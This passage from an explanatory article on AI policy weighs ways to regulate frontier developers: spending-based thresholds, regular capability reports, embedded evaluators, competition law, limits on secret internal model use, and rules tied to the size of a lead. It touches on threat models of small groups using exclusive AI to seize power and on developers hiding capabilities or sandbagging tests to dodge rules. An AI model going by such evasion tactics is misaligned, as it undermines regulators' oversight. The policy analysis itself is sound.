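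The spending test would cover a start-up that has investors but few customers, which California's revenue test can miss. Regulating the company would also cover risks that don't depend on the properties of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the theft of a valuable algorithm, a dishonest employee, and a company that secretly uses a powerful model to trade in financial markets. Covered companies could have to report regularly on new abilities in any model they are training, storing or using, so nobody would have to decide when a slightly altered model counts as a new one.

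These reports would help most in detecting a lead. Like the revenue lines, the $1 billion line doesn't distinguish between companies above it, whether they spend $2 billion or $100 billion. But if all companies above the line had to report on the same dates and in the same form, a regulator could compare their internal models directly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies couldn't easily avoid the rule by splitting themselves up to stay below the line. Courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and there are so few frontier developers that an evasion would be easy to spot. They worry more that dangerous abilities might spread to many smaller companies that the rule wouldn't cover, and they admit that they have no very good answer to this. The rule could also miss a small developer that used one brilliant secret method to pull ahead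 in software long before it spent $1 billion.

### Evaluators, competition law and secret use

Regular reports are reliable only if the companies are honest, so some proposals would put independent evaluators inside them. METR had such access when it assessed Anthropic, and it found an acceleration that outsiders couldn't have established from public scores. But the assessment covered only Anthropic. To find out whether Anthropic was pulling away, evaluators would need the same access to OpenAI and Google at the same time. Each company would then have to trust people who had just seen its rivals' secrets. Evaluators might also hesitate to report something embarrassing if they needed the companies' permission to continue.

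Competition law deals with concentration directly, but mostly after it reaches the market. Authorities can block a leader from buying a struggling rival, or challenge an exclusive contract that ties up the supply of chips. In the United States and the European Union, however, a company may lawfully become dominant by making a better product. Market share is also a poor guide to AI ability, since a company that used its best model only for research might not have an unusually large share.

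The same laws can hinder competitors that want to slow down together. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, researchers at MIT and Columbia used game theory to study such agreements and found that a successful slowdown requires trust and transparency. But rival companies that share their plans and agree to limit output look very much like a cartel, so governments might have to run the exchange of information themselves or give the companies a narrow exemption.

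Other proposals would limit what a developer can do with a model in secret. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that a few people with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power. They recommend that developers disclose what their systems can do and share access with several independent groups, so that no small group inside the company has exclusive use of them. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor. This would address secret use in research more directly, by interrupting the feedback.

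Both ideas depend on knowing what a company runs on its own chips. *Beyond Training* describes technical work on verifying how AI systems are used, but finds that this work and the proposals for regulation have developed largely separately. Without verification, a company that secretly skipped the wait would gain up to three months on honest competitors with each new model. Sharing access, unlike restricting release, lets more people check what the developer is doing, but it also lets more people misuse the model.

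### Penalising whoever leads

A government could instead base its rules on the size of the lead, for example by requiring any developer twice as capable as its nearest rival to share its methods or slow down. Such a rule would catch a growing lead much better than any fixed line. But it would also penalise a company for being ahead, even if it got there by doing better work, and help the runner-up no matter how careless the runner-up was.

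The leader might also become less careful. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader that knows its rival's skill can be only as careful as its lead allows, so halving the lead can halve its maximum level of safety. A rule in one country also would not restrain developers elsewhere. If American companies had to stop whenever they got too far ahead of one another, Chinese developers seven months behind them would have time to catch up.

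Developers would have reason to hide how far ahead they were. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may avoid looking for a dangerous property if finding it triggers regulation. A company near a relative limit could similarly withhold its best model from testing, or release a weaker version to seem only 1.9 times as capable as its rival.

Closer inspection of a company that seems to be pulling ahead would be easier to justify than making it slow down. If the measurement turned out to be wrong, the company would lose some staff time rather than its lead. But inspection would have to start before anyone knew who the leader was. With Anthropic and OpenAI nearly level on public rankings, a regulator would have to examine both companies' internal models to find out which one to watch.
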